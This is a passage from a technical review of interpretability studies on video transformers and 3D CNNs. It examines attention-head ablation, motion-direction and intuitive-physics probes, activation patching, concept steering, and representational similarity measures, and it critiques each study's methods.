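| V-JEPA | −34.3 / +3.9 | −30.6 / +0.8 | −31.1 / +1.8 | −19.3 / +2.5 | 57 of 96 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 / +12.9 | −26.6 / 0.0 | −20.7 / +3.2 | −16.1 / +2.5 | 51 of 96 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 / +6.1 | −51.6 / −5.2 | −10.0 / +2.5 | −11.8 / +2.1 | 46 of 96 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 / +8.6 | −11.1 / 0.0 | −8.9 / +8.9 | −6.1 / +3.2 | 34 of 96 |

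Heads that matter for recognising actions also matter for the other tasks, even for telling instruments apart. The evidence is strongest for V-JEPA, but in VideoMAE V2 the two rankings correlate at only 0.17.

The gains from removing unimportant heads are less certain. The researchers appear to have used the same 280 Action test videos to rank the heads and to measure the gains, so a head whose removal happened to help on those videos would rank near the bottom. The other tasks are a fairer test, and most of the gains on them are small.

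### Immediate effect and importance

A head that changes the tokens a lot isn't necessarily important. Yang and colleagues removed each head in V-JEPA and measured how much the tokens changed, first after the attention step and then after the MLP block. The correlation between the size of the change and the head's importance rank was −0.05 after attention and −0.21 after the MLP block. Because rank 1 is the most important, a negative correlation means that larger changes tend to go with more important heads. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank.

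The MLP block can make a large change in its input irrelevant or a small one important. For example, if one of its units outputs zero for inputs below zero, raising the input from −3 to −1 has no effect, while raising it from 0 to 0.5 does. When the researchers switched off the MLP block in six selected layers, one at a time, some heads in the same layer rose or fell sharply in the ranking.

Another experiment kept only the less important half of V-JEPA's heads and retrained the MLP blocks by feature prediction on SSv2 videos without labels. Accuracy on Action and Object partly recovered. The remaining heads therefore carried information that the original MLP blocks had not made easy to decode.

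Yang and colleagues also tried to predict each head's importance from ten properties, including its attention distances, its depth and the size of its effects. The predictions' correlation with the true ranking was 0.28 for V-JEPA and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the other three models, so most of the variation remained unexplained. In all four models, heads with short spatial attention distances tended to be more important. Another property directly measured how much a head's average attention differs from a fixed 3D filter, but the paper does not list it among the main predictors for any model.

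### Removing the local heads

Locality matters more when many heads are removed together. Removing the quarter of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest spatial distances lowered Action accuracy by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 points for the quarter that were most important individually. The difference is 26 of the 280 test videos. The two sets had limited overlap, so the local heads' individual importance doesn't explain the result.

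The likely reason is that local heads can replace one another. A random trial removes about 24 of the 96 most local heads, and the other 72 can make up for much of the loss, but far fewer substitutes remain when all 96 are removed. The result was the same in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, but in VideoMAE the two kinds of removal caused similar losses.

Replacing a head's output with its average may also disrupt local heads more than heads that attend evenly. A head with perfectly even attention gives every token in a clip the same output, so averaging removes only the differences between clips. For a local head, averaging also removes the differences between positions within a clip.

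Yang and colleagues tested how local heads affect distant parts of the clip by keeping only the more local or the more global half of V-JEPA's heads. They changed the token at the centre of the grid by 2% of its length and measured how much the 52 tokens along the edge of the same time step responded. The edge tokens responded more with the global half in early layers, but more with the local half in later layers.

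Small steps over many layers can carry information from the centre of the grid to its edge. If each layer replaces every token with the average of itself and its two neighbours in the same row, information moves by at most one patch per layer. The variance of the distance travelled grows by 2/3 per layer, so after 24 layers it is 16 and the typical distance is 4 patches. The edge is 6 or 7 patches from the centre, so a noticeable share of the information reaches it. A 3D CNN spreads information in the same way.

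But changing a single token puts global heads at a disadvantage. If a head divides its attention evenly among 1,568 tokens, each token contributes less than 0.1% of the head's output. The global half also gave weaker responses overall, not just at the edge. Changing a larger region would be a fairer test of what global heads transmit.

### Fixed kernels in place of attention

If local heads work like filters, fixed weights should be able to replace their attention. Yang and colleagues averaged each head's attention over the training videos to get $\bar a_{ij}$. They then averaged again over all pairs of tokens with the same offset in space and time:

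$$K(\delta) = \operatorname{mean}_{\,j-i=\delta}\ \bar a_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{K(j-i)}{\sum_m K(m-i)}$$

The result is a fixed kernel. It still combines the value vectors of the current video, but its weights are the same for every video. The researchers replaced the attention of whole sets of heads in this way and measured accuracy on Action.

| Heads affected, V-JEPA | Loss when removed | Share recovered by kernels | Points recovered | Remaining loss |
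|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most spatially local quarter | 43.6 | 56% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| Most important quarter | 34.3 | 27% | 9.3 | 25.0 |

For the most temporally local quarter of heads, the kernels recovered 75% of the loss. Much of what these heads contribute therefore doesn't depend on attending to different tokens for each video. The individually important heads seem to depend on this much more.

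These kernels differ from ordinary convolution filters in two ways. On a grid of 8 × 14 × 14 tokens, a kernel can have a weight for each of the 15 × 27 × 27 = 10,935 possible offsets, whereas a 3 × 3 × 3 filter covers only 27. A convolution also mixes channels differently at each offset, while a head uses the same value matrix for all offsets.

The unrecovered loss has several possible causes. Some heads may need to respond to the content of the video, and others may behave differently in the middle of the frame than at its edges. The kernel averages away both kinds of variation. Using $\bar a_{ij}$ itself as the fixed weights would separate these two causes. The later layers also didn't adapt to the replacement, and retraining them might recover more of the loss. However, a kernel that only passes on each token's own value might also recover part of the loss, so comparing the learned kernels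 with this simpler one would show how much their shape matters.

For image models, *Pruning Self-attentions into Convolutional Layers in Single Path* (2021) describes a method that automatically turns some attention layers into convolutions that need less computation. For video, the kernel results cover one transformer and one small task. Yang and colleagues did not test a 3D CNN, so they compare attention with the mathematical form of a convolution rather than with learned filters. The experiment with the central token would work almost unchanged on a 3D CNN, because it only requires changing one position and measuring the response elsewhere.

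### Removing whole layers

Removing entire layers is a coarser way to find out what a transformer can do without. Panadero Palenzuela, Schörkhuber and Gelautz (2025), in *Importance-Guided Interpretability and Pruning for Video Transformers in Driver Action Recognition*, did this with TimeSformer, Video Swin and MViT. All three had learned from Kinetics-400 labels before further training on UCF101 or on the team's own videos of drivers. The score for a layer or a head is

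$$R = \tfrac12\left(\,|P(c)-P'(c)| + \text{JSD}(P,P')\right)$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the predicted probabilities before and after removal, $c$ is the correct class, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities from 0 to 1. The score counts changes in either direction. A layer whose removal raises the probability of the correct class from 0.6 to 0.9 can therefore look as relevant as one whose removal lowers it to 0.3.

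*Vision Transformer Interpretability for Video-based Action Recognition* (Panadero Palenzuela, 2025) gives the fuller results. The table shows accuracy before and after removing the least relevant layers, without retraining.

| | Layers removed | Computation saved | Accuracy, UCF101 | Accuracy, drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 3 of 12 | 24.9% | 91.0% → 58.3% | 85.9% → 52.8% |
| Video Swin | 6 of 24 | 23.5% | 91.2% → 86.1% | 89.0% → 88.0% |
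| MViT | 5 of 16 | 25.6% | 94.0% → 91.1% | 90.8% → 87.0% |

TimeSformer lost far more accuracy than the other two for a similar saving. Panadero Palenzuela suggests that its 12 identical layers contribute more equally. TimeSformer is also the shallowest of the three, and each of its layers contains two attention steps, one over time and one over space, so the results don't show whether restricting attention to windows makes a network easier to prune.

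The first layer was the most relevant in all three models. Removing it alone lowered TimeSformer's UCF101 accuracy to 6.9%. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found important heads more often in the middle or later layers. A difference between the tests could explain this, because removing the first layer along with its MLP block gives every later layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. The drop in accuracy shows that the later layers depend on the first, but not that the first layer's attention heads have a special function.

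Some individual attention heads appear to follow content. In the second-to-last layer of Video Swin, one attention head attends to the driver's head and is the most relevant one for classes such as talking and putting on sunglasses. The supplement to *Importance-Guided Interpretability and Pruning* shows the same attention head attending to the heads of violin players in UCF101. This favours the explanation based on content over the possibility that the attention head only learned where the driver's head appears in the fixed camera's frame.

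### What attention can lose about motion

An attention head that follows content can lose the direction of motion. Suppose a token showing a ball attends to its best match in the next frame. The head returns much the same value vector whether the ball has moved left or right. The attention weights for left, centre and right might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in one case and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the other, but the layer uses them only to average the value vectors and then discards them. The output contains the direction only if the value vector contains the ball's position.

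Zhuang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Renaissance of Explicit Motion Information Mining from Transformers for Action Recognition*, compare attention with a cost volume, a tool from optical flow estimation. A cost volume measures how similar a patch is to each patch in a small neighbourhood of the next frame, and stores these similarities as features in a fixed order of offsets. They built this into every second transformer block and report better accuracy than earlier methods, especially on Something-Something. This suggests that the added information is useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary attention fails to learn it.

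Their evidence for a weakness in existing transformers is thin. One transformer, for example, beat a convolutional network called TDN by a relative 5.1% on Kinetics-400 but only 2.8% on SSv2. TDN is a 2D CNN that uses differences between frames, so it is a strong competitor on motion and not a typical 3D CNN.

Heads with fixed offsets could preserve direction without a cost volume. A head that always takes its value from the left returns the ball for one direction of motion and the background for the other, as a convolution filter would. This could be one reason why V-JEPA needs its local heads. Yang and colleagues report the kernel replacement only for Action. Repeating it on their Direction task would show whether fixed offsets are enough to tell left from right.

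## Reading motion and physical events from the layers

Yang and colleagues removed attention heads and measured how well a classifier could still tell left from right. Another approach is to leave the network intact and train a separate linear probe on each layer to find where the direction of motion becomes readable.

### Building a probe for direction

The probe needs clips whose direction of motion is known exactly, so researchers often generate them by computer. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling across a floor, seen from above, using seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. The frozen network processes each clip, and averaging a layer's tokens over all places and times gives one vector $h$ per clip.

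An angle is a poor target for a linear probe because 0° and 360° are the same direction. If a probe hesitates between 350° and 10°, it may settle on the average, 180°, which is the opposite direction. The probe therefore predicts the angle's sine and cosine:

$$(\hat s, \hat c) = Wh + b, \qquad \hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\hat s, \hat c)$$

For a ball moving at 135°, the targets are 0.71 (the sine) and −0.71 (the cosine). If the probe outputs 0.60 and −0.80, the decoded direction is 143°, an error of 8°. Random guesses would be off by 90° on average. Researchers also report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the targets that the probe explains.

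In V-JEPA 2 Large, $h$ has 1,024 channels, more than the number of clips. A linear probe with more channels than training clips can fit even random labels, so only its score on clips it was not trained on is informative. Joseph and colleagues split the clips into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four.

Testing on held-out clips doesn't rule out a cue that is present in every clip. The ball's average position is such a cue, because a ball that moves right spends more of the clip on the right. At the highest speed, the ball travels 4.4 metres from a starting point somewhere in a 4-metre square. With these settings, a linear fit to average position alone would explain about a third of the variation in direction. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich avoided this problem in their ball clips by making every position equally likely at every moment. The best scores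 of Joseph and colleagues are far too high for average position to explain, but it may contribute to moderate scores in early layers.

### The rise at one-third depth

Joseph and colleagues probed three sizes of V-JEPA 2 as well as VideoMAE V2, all trained without labels. They used the ball clips and IntPhys, a set of rendered videos in matched pairs. One video in each pair is physically possible, while in the other an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to a new path. The two versions differ at a single breakpoint, so one ordinary-looking frame is not enough to tell them apart.

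In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, linear probe scores on IntPhys were near 50% in the early layers, then rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. Joseph and colleagues call this the Physics Emergence Zone. Scores were highest in the middle third and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE V2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones didn't show it reliably, so being a video transformer is not enough to produce the pattern.

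The rise appeared in a probe for detecting shuffled videos, but not in probes for counting objects, classifying still images or recognising SSv2 actions, so it does not occur for every task as depth increases.

In the ball clips, direction became readable at about the same depth, whereas speed was readable from the first layers. This is probably because each input patch covers two frames, so the first block can already respond to the amount of change between them, which grows with speed. Working out which way the ball went takes more processing.

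Acceleration was also readable in early layers, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks don't have to compute velocity first. But every accelerating ball in their clips started from rest, so its average speed was proportional to its acceleration, and a probe trained to predict acceleration could be reading speed instead. Clips with different starting speeds would separate the two.

In V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers, probes on individual patches began to detect the ball's direction between layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), about one-third of the way through the network. At about the same point, a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. Probes on the average of all patches had already given moderate scores in earlier layers, so the network seems to gather scattered signals and then distribute the result across the frame.

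The same rise appeared on CLEVRER, a set of rendered videos with several moving objects. The scores were much lower, with an $R^2$ of at most about 0.2 when averaged by object shape, so the near-perfect results for a single ball don't carry over to busier scenes.

### A code spread over many dimensions

Many units in the MLP block at layer 8 respond most to one direction and progressively less to others. Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's response $y$ with

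$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta$$

If $\beta_{\cos}$ is 3 and $\beta_{\sin}$ is 4, the unit's preferred direction is 53°. Its response is 5 above $\beta_0$ for motion in that direction and 5 below $\beta_0$ for motion in the opposite direction. The preferred directions of different units cover the whole circle, as they do among motion-sensitive neurons in primates.

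To estimate how many dimensions carry this information, the researchers trained a probe, removed the directions it used from the features, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. Removing all the information about motion direction took about 40 to 50 probes at one-third depth and up to 80 near the output. Removing the information that distinguishes possible from impossible events took about 20.

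These counts may be too high. A probe trained on a few hundred clips only approximates the signal's direction. If the probe's direction is 30° away from the true one, removing it leaves a component half the signal's original length, which the next probe can still find. The count also changed with the data and the cut-off. For the intervention described next, 25 probes trained on 240 clips were enough to bring the $R^2$ below 0.1.

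That intervention shifted the features so that several of these probes would all decode a direction of 90°. A separate probe, trained on 103 other clips, decoded direction from the shifted features of those clips. Its estimates' average distance from 90° fell from 82.9° to 11.9° when the intervention used 20 probes, but stayed above 50° with one to five. Direction is therefore not stored along a single line that one adjustment could control. The experiment measures only what a probe decodes, and does not show that V-JEPA 2 would predict a ball moving at 90°.

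Joseph and colleagues then compared the directions used by the motion probes with those used by the IntPhys probes. At layer 8, the motion probes spanned 136 of the 1,024 dimensions. These dimensions captured 12.9% of the IntPhys directions, equivalent to an angle of about 69°. This is about what chance would give, since a random set of 136 dimensions would capture 13.3% on average. The researchers conclude that the network doesn't reuse its representation of motion to judge whether an event is possible.

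This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The successive motion probes are orthogonal by construction yet all decode the same property, so two probes can be orthogonal and still depend on the same information. A more direct test would remove the motion dimensions and check whether the IntPhys probe still works. It would also help to know how much two sets of motion probes overlap when trained on different videos.

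### Blocking nearby attention

Attention heads with unusually short reach appear at the same depth in V-JEPA 2, alongside long-range ones. To test whether nearby attention matters, Joseph and colleagues set the attention weights between nearby tokens to zero in these layers and rescaled the rest. They measured distance in patches and time steps, on a grid of 8 × 14 × 14 tokens.

| Attention removed | Direction of ball, $R^2$ | Possible or impossible | Still images |
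|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Removing both kinds of nearby attention almost destroyed the information about direction but hardly changed still-image classification. Removing either kind alone had little effect on the direction information. These results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that removing V-JEPA's most local heads together greatly impairs the model.

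The table suggests that direction and physical plausibility depend on partly different attention mechanisms, although the researchers infer that they depend on the same one. Removing attention within three time steps reduced the plausibility probe to chance but left most of the information about direction, while the combined removal eliminated far more of that information. The three-step condition also blocks 69% of all token pairs, so it is a poor test of local attention. All the published conditions remove nearby attention, so removing an equal amount of distant attention would be a useful comparison.

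### Camera motion and harder physics tests

Later studies used more varied videos. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2 Large and Giant and on VideoMAE V2 Giant to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about camera motion, such as whether the camera pans left. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a clip with the motion gets a higher score than one without it, so chance is 50%. The average AUC on test videos was 91.0% for V-JEPA 2 Large, 90.2% for V-JEPA 2 Giant and 93.8% for VideoMAE V2 Giant.

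Camera motion was largely readable a fifth of the way through the networks and usually most readable at 60–70% of their depth, a more gradual rise than for the rolling ball. When a camera pans, the whole frame moves and many patches carry the same signal, so averaging them may make the motion readable in earlier layers. The study includes neither a 3D CNN nor an image model applied frame by frame, so it can't show how much of the result depends on attention, or even on combining frames.

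On IntPhys 2, a newer set of possible and impossible events in more complex scenes, probes of the same networks stayed near chance at every layer. Musa and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks encode little about deeper physical rules, but some of their results suggest a problem with the probes. One probe had an AUC of 25.8% on its own training clips, so reversing its output would have given 74.2%.

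The way Musa and colleagues divided the clips could also have lowered the scores. Each IntPhys 2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips that look much alike. If a random split puts just one of a scene's possible clips in the test set, one possible and two impossible clips remain for training. A probe that recognises the scene will then tend to classify the test clip as impossible, which is wrong. Musa and colleagues describe a split balanced by label but don't mention keeping each scene's clips in the same set.

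Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, did keep them together and got clearly better results. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. They also used Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), where a probe must classify both of two similar videos correctly and independent guesses would succeed on 25% of pairs. The table gives each model's best layer, first for a linear probe and then for a probe with its own attention layers.

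| | IntPhys 2, linear / attentive | MVP, linear / attentive |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% / 64.7% | 47.5% / 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% / 66.0% | 47.9% / 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% / 73.9% | 35.8% / 91.9% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 51.0% / 58.8% | 36.0% / 89.9% |
| LTX-Video, a video generator | 49.7% / 48.4% | 50.2% / 83.0% |

Even the linear probes scored well above chance on IntPhys 2, so the features contain some information about these events. The attentive probes' scores are weaker evidence of this, because those probes may compute the motion themselves. Comparing clips within a scene is also easier than the task Musa and colleagues set, because differences between scenes don't matter.

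Depth mattered here too. With a small non-linear probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% (chance level) on IntPhys 2 a quarter of the way through the network and 54% three quarters of the way through. On MVP its last layer scored highest, so the decline towards the output that Joseph and colleagues found is not universal. Punzo and colleagues tested only four depths per network, too few to locate a sharp rise.

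*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduces the rise in V-JEPA 2 and reports that physical information is also easiest to read at middle-to-late depth in three video generators. It suggests that this is a general property of video models, but all three generators are transformers. The result therefore extends the pattern to other training methods, not to convolutional networks.

Musa and colleagues also examined how V-JEPA 2 Large represents camera motion over time. Within one clip, the features at successive moments form a smooth curve. The researchers moved between two points on this curve, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the features in between. The fitted curve stayed closer to the clip's real features, but this was almost guaranteed because it was fitted to those same features. Testing the curve on features left out of the fitting, such as those from every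 second time step, would be more informative.

### Activation patching

A probe reads information from a network but can't show which parts of the network produced it. Activation patching tests this by copying an internal result from one run into another. Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, applied it to ViViT, a 12-layer video transformer trained on Kinetics-400 labels. The study used two bowling clips, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. ViViT labels both "bowling", with almost equal scores of 17.0 and 16.5 before conversion to probabilities.

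The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the strike clip and store the output of every attention and MLP block.
2. Run the gutter clip and store its features in the last layer.
3. Run the gutter clip again, but replace the output of one block with the stored output from the strike clip. The later layers continue from there as usual.
4. Measure how far the last layer's features have moved towards those of the strike clip.

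If $\Delta$ is the difference between the strike and gutter features in the last layer, and $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the change that the replacement causes, Chereddy's score is

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{patch}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\;\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{patch}}\cdot\Delta)\times 100\%$$

He reports it for both kinds of block in layers 4 to 10.

| Layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
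|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 54.4% | 50.2% | 43.6% | 40.4% | 37.7% | 44.4% | 47.6% |
| MLP | 60.2% | 57.5% | 49.1% | 42.6% | 42.1% | 58.7% | 43.4% |

Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence, such as the contact between ball and pins, and that the MLP blocks combine it into a concept of success. The MLP blocks did score higher than attention in six of the seven layers, but usually by only two to seven percentage points. Attention scored higher in layer 10.

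The score also depends more on the size of a change than on its direction. Suppose $\Delta$ is (10, 0) and a replacement changes the features by (1, 5). This change has a length of 5.1 and a small component in the direction of $\Delta$, so it counts as 51% recovery, although it covers only 10% of the distance towards the strike clip. A block that strongly disturbs the features can therefore get a high score without carrying any information about the outcome. The 14 scores also add up to 672%, so they are not shares of a single total.

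A larger problem is that the study has only one pair of clips. The two clips differ in many ways besides the outcome, and a linear probe could tell them apart perfectly from the first layer. Chereddy acknowledges that the blocks he identified may respond to details such as the background. Copying from a second gutter clip would show how much "recovery" comes from irrelevant differences between videos.

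The division of labour in the title is partly true of any transformer, since only attention can move information between tokens. To test the separate claim that the MLP blocks create the concept of success, a researcher could probe the input and output of each block on many pairs of successes and failures, and check whether the outcome is readable only from the output. The Outcome task of Yang and colleagues, which is to identify whether an action succeeds, already provides suitable videos. The two bowling clips show only that ViViT's internal features can differ while its label stays the same, which is unsurprising because any two videos produce different features.

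### Pushing features along a concept direction

Another intervention adds a chosen vector to the features of a single clip. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a linear probe at each layer of VideoMAE-Base to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos. The probe's normalized weights, $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$, point towards "impossible". Alam then added $\alpha v$ to every token, using a positive $\alpha$ to steer towards "impossible" and a negative $\alpha$ to steer towards "possible", and measured the result with the probe at layer 5.

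On 72 test videos, the average probability of "impossible" was 0.595 without steering. It rose to 1.0 at $\alpha = 5$ and fell to about 0 at $\alpha = -5$. Positive steering changed the classification of 25% of the videos, so that all 72 were classified as "impossible", and negative steering changed the other 75%, so that all 72 were classified as "possible".

These effects look dramatic, but they follow from the arithmetic. Adding $\alpha v$ to every token adds $\alpha v$ to their average, and the probe's score becomes

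$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)+b = w\cdot h + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

The probe's score must rise with $\alpha$ regardless of what the direction represents. A direction from a probe trained on random labels would raise that probe's score just as well.

As his main control, Alam added the vector at each layer in turn. It changed 25% of classifications when added at layers 0 to 5 and none at layers 6 to 11, and he concludes that the effect is specific to the zone that Joseph and colleagues identified. But information in this network only moves forward, so a change at layer 6 or later can't affect a probe at layer 5, and the result for those layers would be zero in any feedforward network. The changes at layers 0 to 4 are slightly more informative because they had to pass through other layers before reaching the probe.

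The probe scores also show no clear rise with depth. Accuracy was 69.8% at layer 0 and 70.1% at layer 5, a difference much smaller than the variation between test folds. This agrees with the finding that smaller VideoMAE V2 models show no reliable rise, and it suggests that a simple visual cue may be enough to reach 70% on these 360 videos.

Alam also measured an angle of 90.0° between the plausibility direction and a direction for left or right motion. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle, so this is weak evidence that the network represents the two properties separately.

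A stronger experiment would measure the network's own output. VideoMAE's decoder can reconstruct hidden patches, so steering towards "impossible" should change the reconstructed event if the direction has the meaning Alam gives it. Steering with random vectors of the same length would be the natural comparison. Li and colleagues came closer to this by altering single features, which changed the action that VideoMAE's own classifier predicted.

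### Direction selectivity in 3D CNNs

We know of no layer-by-layer direction probing, activation patching or concept steering on I3D or SlowFast, though such work may exist. The closest evidence comes from studies that test 3D CNNs as models of brain areas that process motion.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*, trained a 3D ResNet-18 on UCF101 without labels. The network learned to produce similar features for two clips from the same video and different features for clips from other videos. A second term in the loss encouraged nearby units on a simulated sheet of cortex to respond similarly. The researchers compared the seventh of the network's nine layers with the middle temporal area (MT) of the macaque brain, where most neurons respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion.

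They tested the units with drifting gratings, which are striped patterns that move at right angles to the stripes:

$$I(x,y,t) = \tfrac12\left[1 + \sin\left(2\pi f\,(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta - vt)\right)\right]$$

With $f = 0.05$ cycles per pixel and $v = 4$ pixels per frame, the stripes repeat every 20 pixels and move one full repeat every five frames. Gratings that drift left and right show the same still images in opposite orders, so a unit whose average response differs between the two directions must combine frames. This makes drifting gratings a cleaner test of motion than a rolling ball.

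About 72% of the units passed the researchers' threshold for direction selectivity, compared with about 80% of neurons in macaque MT. The median selectivity index was 0.68 in the network and about 0.77 in the macaque. Under one common definition, a unit with an index of 0.7 responds 30% as strongly to the opposite direction as to its preferred one. Units also had a sharp preference for one direction when the network trained without the cortical term, so the term is not needed for direction selectivity.

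This is direct evidence that a 3D CNN can learn many direction-selective units without optical flow input. The evidence comes from one layer of one network, and the researchers chose that layer for its position in the hierarchy, so it can't show where selectivity begins. Untrained filters may also have some selectivity by chance, since a random 3D filter rarely responds equally to opposite movements.

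*STSBench* (2026) compares how well features from different layers of 3D CNNs predict recordings from MT and a neighbouring motion area, MST. In a 3D ResNet trained on Kinetics, earlier layers predicted the neurons better than later ones. This could mean that motion information is most accessible early in the network and that later layers replace it with features for recognising actions. But the neurons also respond to other properties of a video, including contrast and position, so a good prediction does not show that a layer has a readable direction for motion.

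A simple example suggests that direction could become readable earlier in a 3D CNN than in a video transformer. A bright dot, with value 1 on a background of 0, moves one pixel per frame along a row. A filter adds the value at one position to the value one pixel further right in the next frame, subtracts 1, and turns negative results into zero. If the dot moves right, the sum reaches 2 and the filter outputs 1 at every step. If it moves left, the sum never exceeds 1 and the output is always 0. Because the same filter applies at every position, the channel's average gives the direction wherever the dot is. One convolutional layer can therefore make a simple dot's direction readable, while V-JEPA 2 needs about eight layers to do this for a ball.

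A trained 3D CNN may not use its early filters this way, and real objects are larger and move at many speeds. The channel correlations of Kowal and colleagues fit the idea that the two kinds of network differ, since dynamic information rose towards mid-depth in two label-trained transformers but changed little with depth in most of the 3D CNNs. However, those measurements combine many kinds of motion and do not isolate direction. Nobody has yet run the same direction probe on both kinds of network, so the rise at one-third depth is a finding about certain large self-supervised transformers and has not been shown to be specific to attention.

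## Similarity, generalisation and the effect of training

A direction probe tests for one property at a time. Researchers can also compare two networks' whole representations without choosing a property first. They usually compare how each network relates the same set of videos to one another, because a given channel of a 3D CNN has no counterpart in a transformer and the two layers may have different numbers of channels. If videos that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in the other's, the two representations are similar in this sense, whichever channels are responsible.

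### Centred kernel alignment

To compare two layers, a researcher runs the same $n$ videos through both networks. The matrix $X$ holds the first layer's features, with one row per video and one column per channel, and $Y$ holds the second layer's. After subtracting each column's mean, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

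where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's channels into new combinations doesn't change it, and neither does multiplying all of them by the same number.

Suppose network A has one channel for the object in a clip and one for the direction of movement, while network B has a channel for the object only:

| Clip | A, object | A, direction | B, object |
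|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Door closing | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Drawer opening | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Drawer closing | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Here $Y^\top X$ is (12, 0), so the numerator is 144. $X^\top X$ has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives a norm of 36.2, and $Y^\top Y$ is 4. CKA is therefore 144/(36.2 × 4), or 0.99. The score is almost perfect even though B does not distinguish opening from closing, because the object channel in A has nine times the variance of the direction channel and dominates the result.

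CKA can also be low when two networks encode the same properties. If network C has the same two channels as A but with strengths of 1 for the object and 3 for direction, its CKA with A is only 0.22, even though a linear probe could decode both properties perfectly from either network.

Using too few videos can also inflate the score. For unrelated random features with $p$ channels in each layer and $n$ videos, CKA is about $p/(p+n)$. With 1,024 channels, this is 0.91 for 102 videos and 0.09 for 10,000. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because real channels are correlated, and corrected versions of CKA remove most of it. Inflation is still a particular risk for video, because a ViT-Base layer with 1,568 tokens has 1.2 million numbers per clip. Averaging over all the tokens reduces this to 768 numbers, which lowers the formula's value to 0.07 with 10,000 videos, but it discards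 the order of events.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with a dissimilarity for each pair of videos. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are a layer's feature vectors for two videos and $r$ is the Pearson correlation, then

$$D_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j), \qquad \text{RSA} = \rho\left(D^X, D^Y\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values. If three pairs of videos have dissimilarities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in one network and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in another, the score is 1. RSA leaves out each video's comparison with itself, so unrelated random features score close to 0. But a strong difference in appearance can still hide a weak difference in movement, as it does in CKA.

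A third option is regression, in which a researcher fits weights that predict one network's features from the other's. This can recover a weak signal. Regression would predict C's channels perfectly from A's but would fail to predict A's direction channel from B's. Reweighting features can also make different networks look equally good, which is why Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues (2025) preferred RSA in *One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos*.

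### Comparing layers directly

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared layers this way for still images in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* Sartzetaki and colleagues report that, in this study, the first 60 or so layers of a CNN resembled only about the first 30 of a transformer. The transformer's representations also changed less with depth, while the CNN's early and late layers differed clearly. A CNN layer and a transformer layer at the same relative depth may therefore be at different stages of processing.

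An equivalent map for video would show whether any transformer layer resembles the middle layers of I3D or SlowFast. None of the large video studies described below includes such a map, though one may exist elsewhere.

The closest design is in *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity* (Gamal, Ehab and colleagues, 2024), which used regression to predict the features of four target networks from those of other networks. The targets were two convolutional networks (a 2D CNN and I3D) and two transformers (an image transformer and MViT), with one of each pair processing temporal information. The aim was to test whether regression could identify the kind of network that produced the features before using it on brain recordings, where nobody knows the right answer. But the regression combines all of the source network's layers with learned weights and averages features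 over time, so it can't show which layers correspond or whether two networks represent the order of events in the same way.

### Networks and brains

Researchers can use brain recordings as a common reference for networks they haven't compared directly. Sartzetaki and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Ten people had each watched 102 three-second videos, seeing every video ten times. The researchers reduced each layer of 99 networks to 100 dimensions, then calculated RSA scores between the layers and 17 brain regions. The 102 videos form 5,151 pairs.

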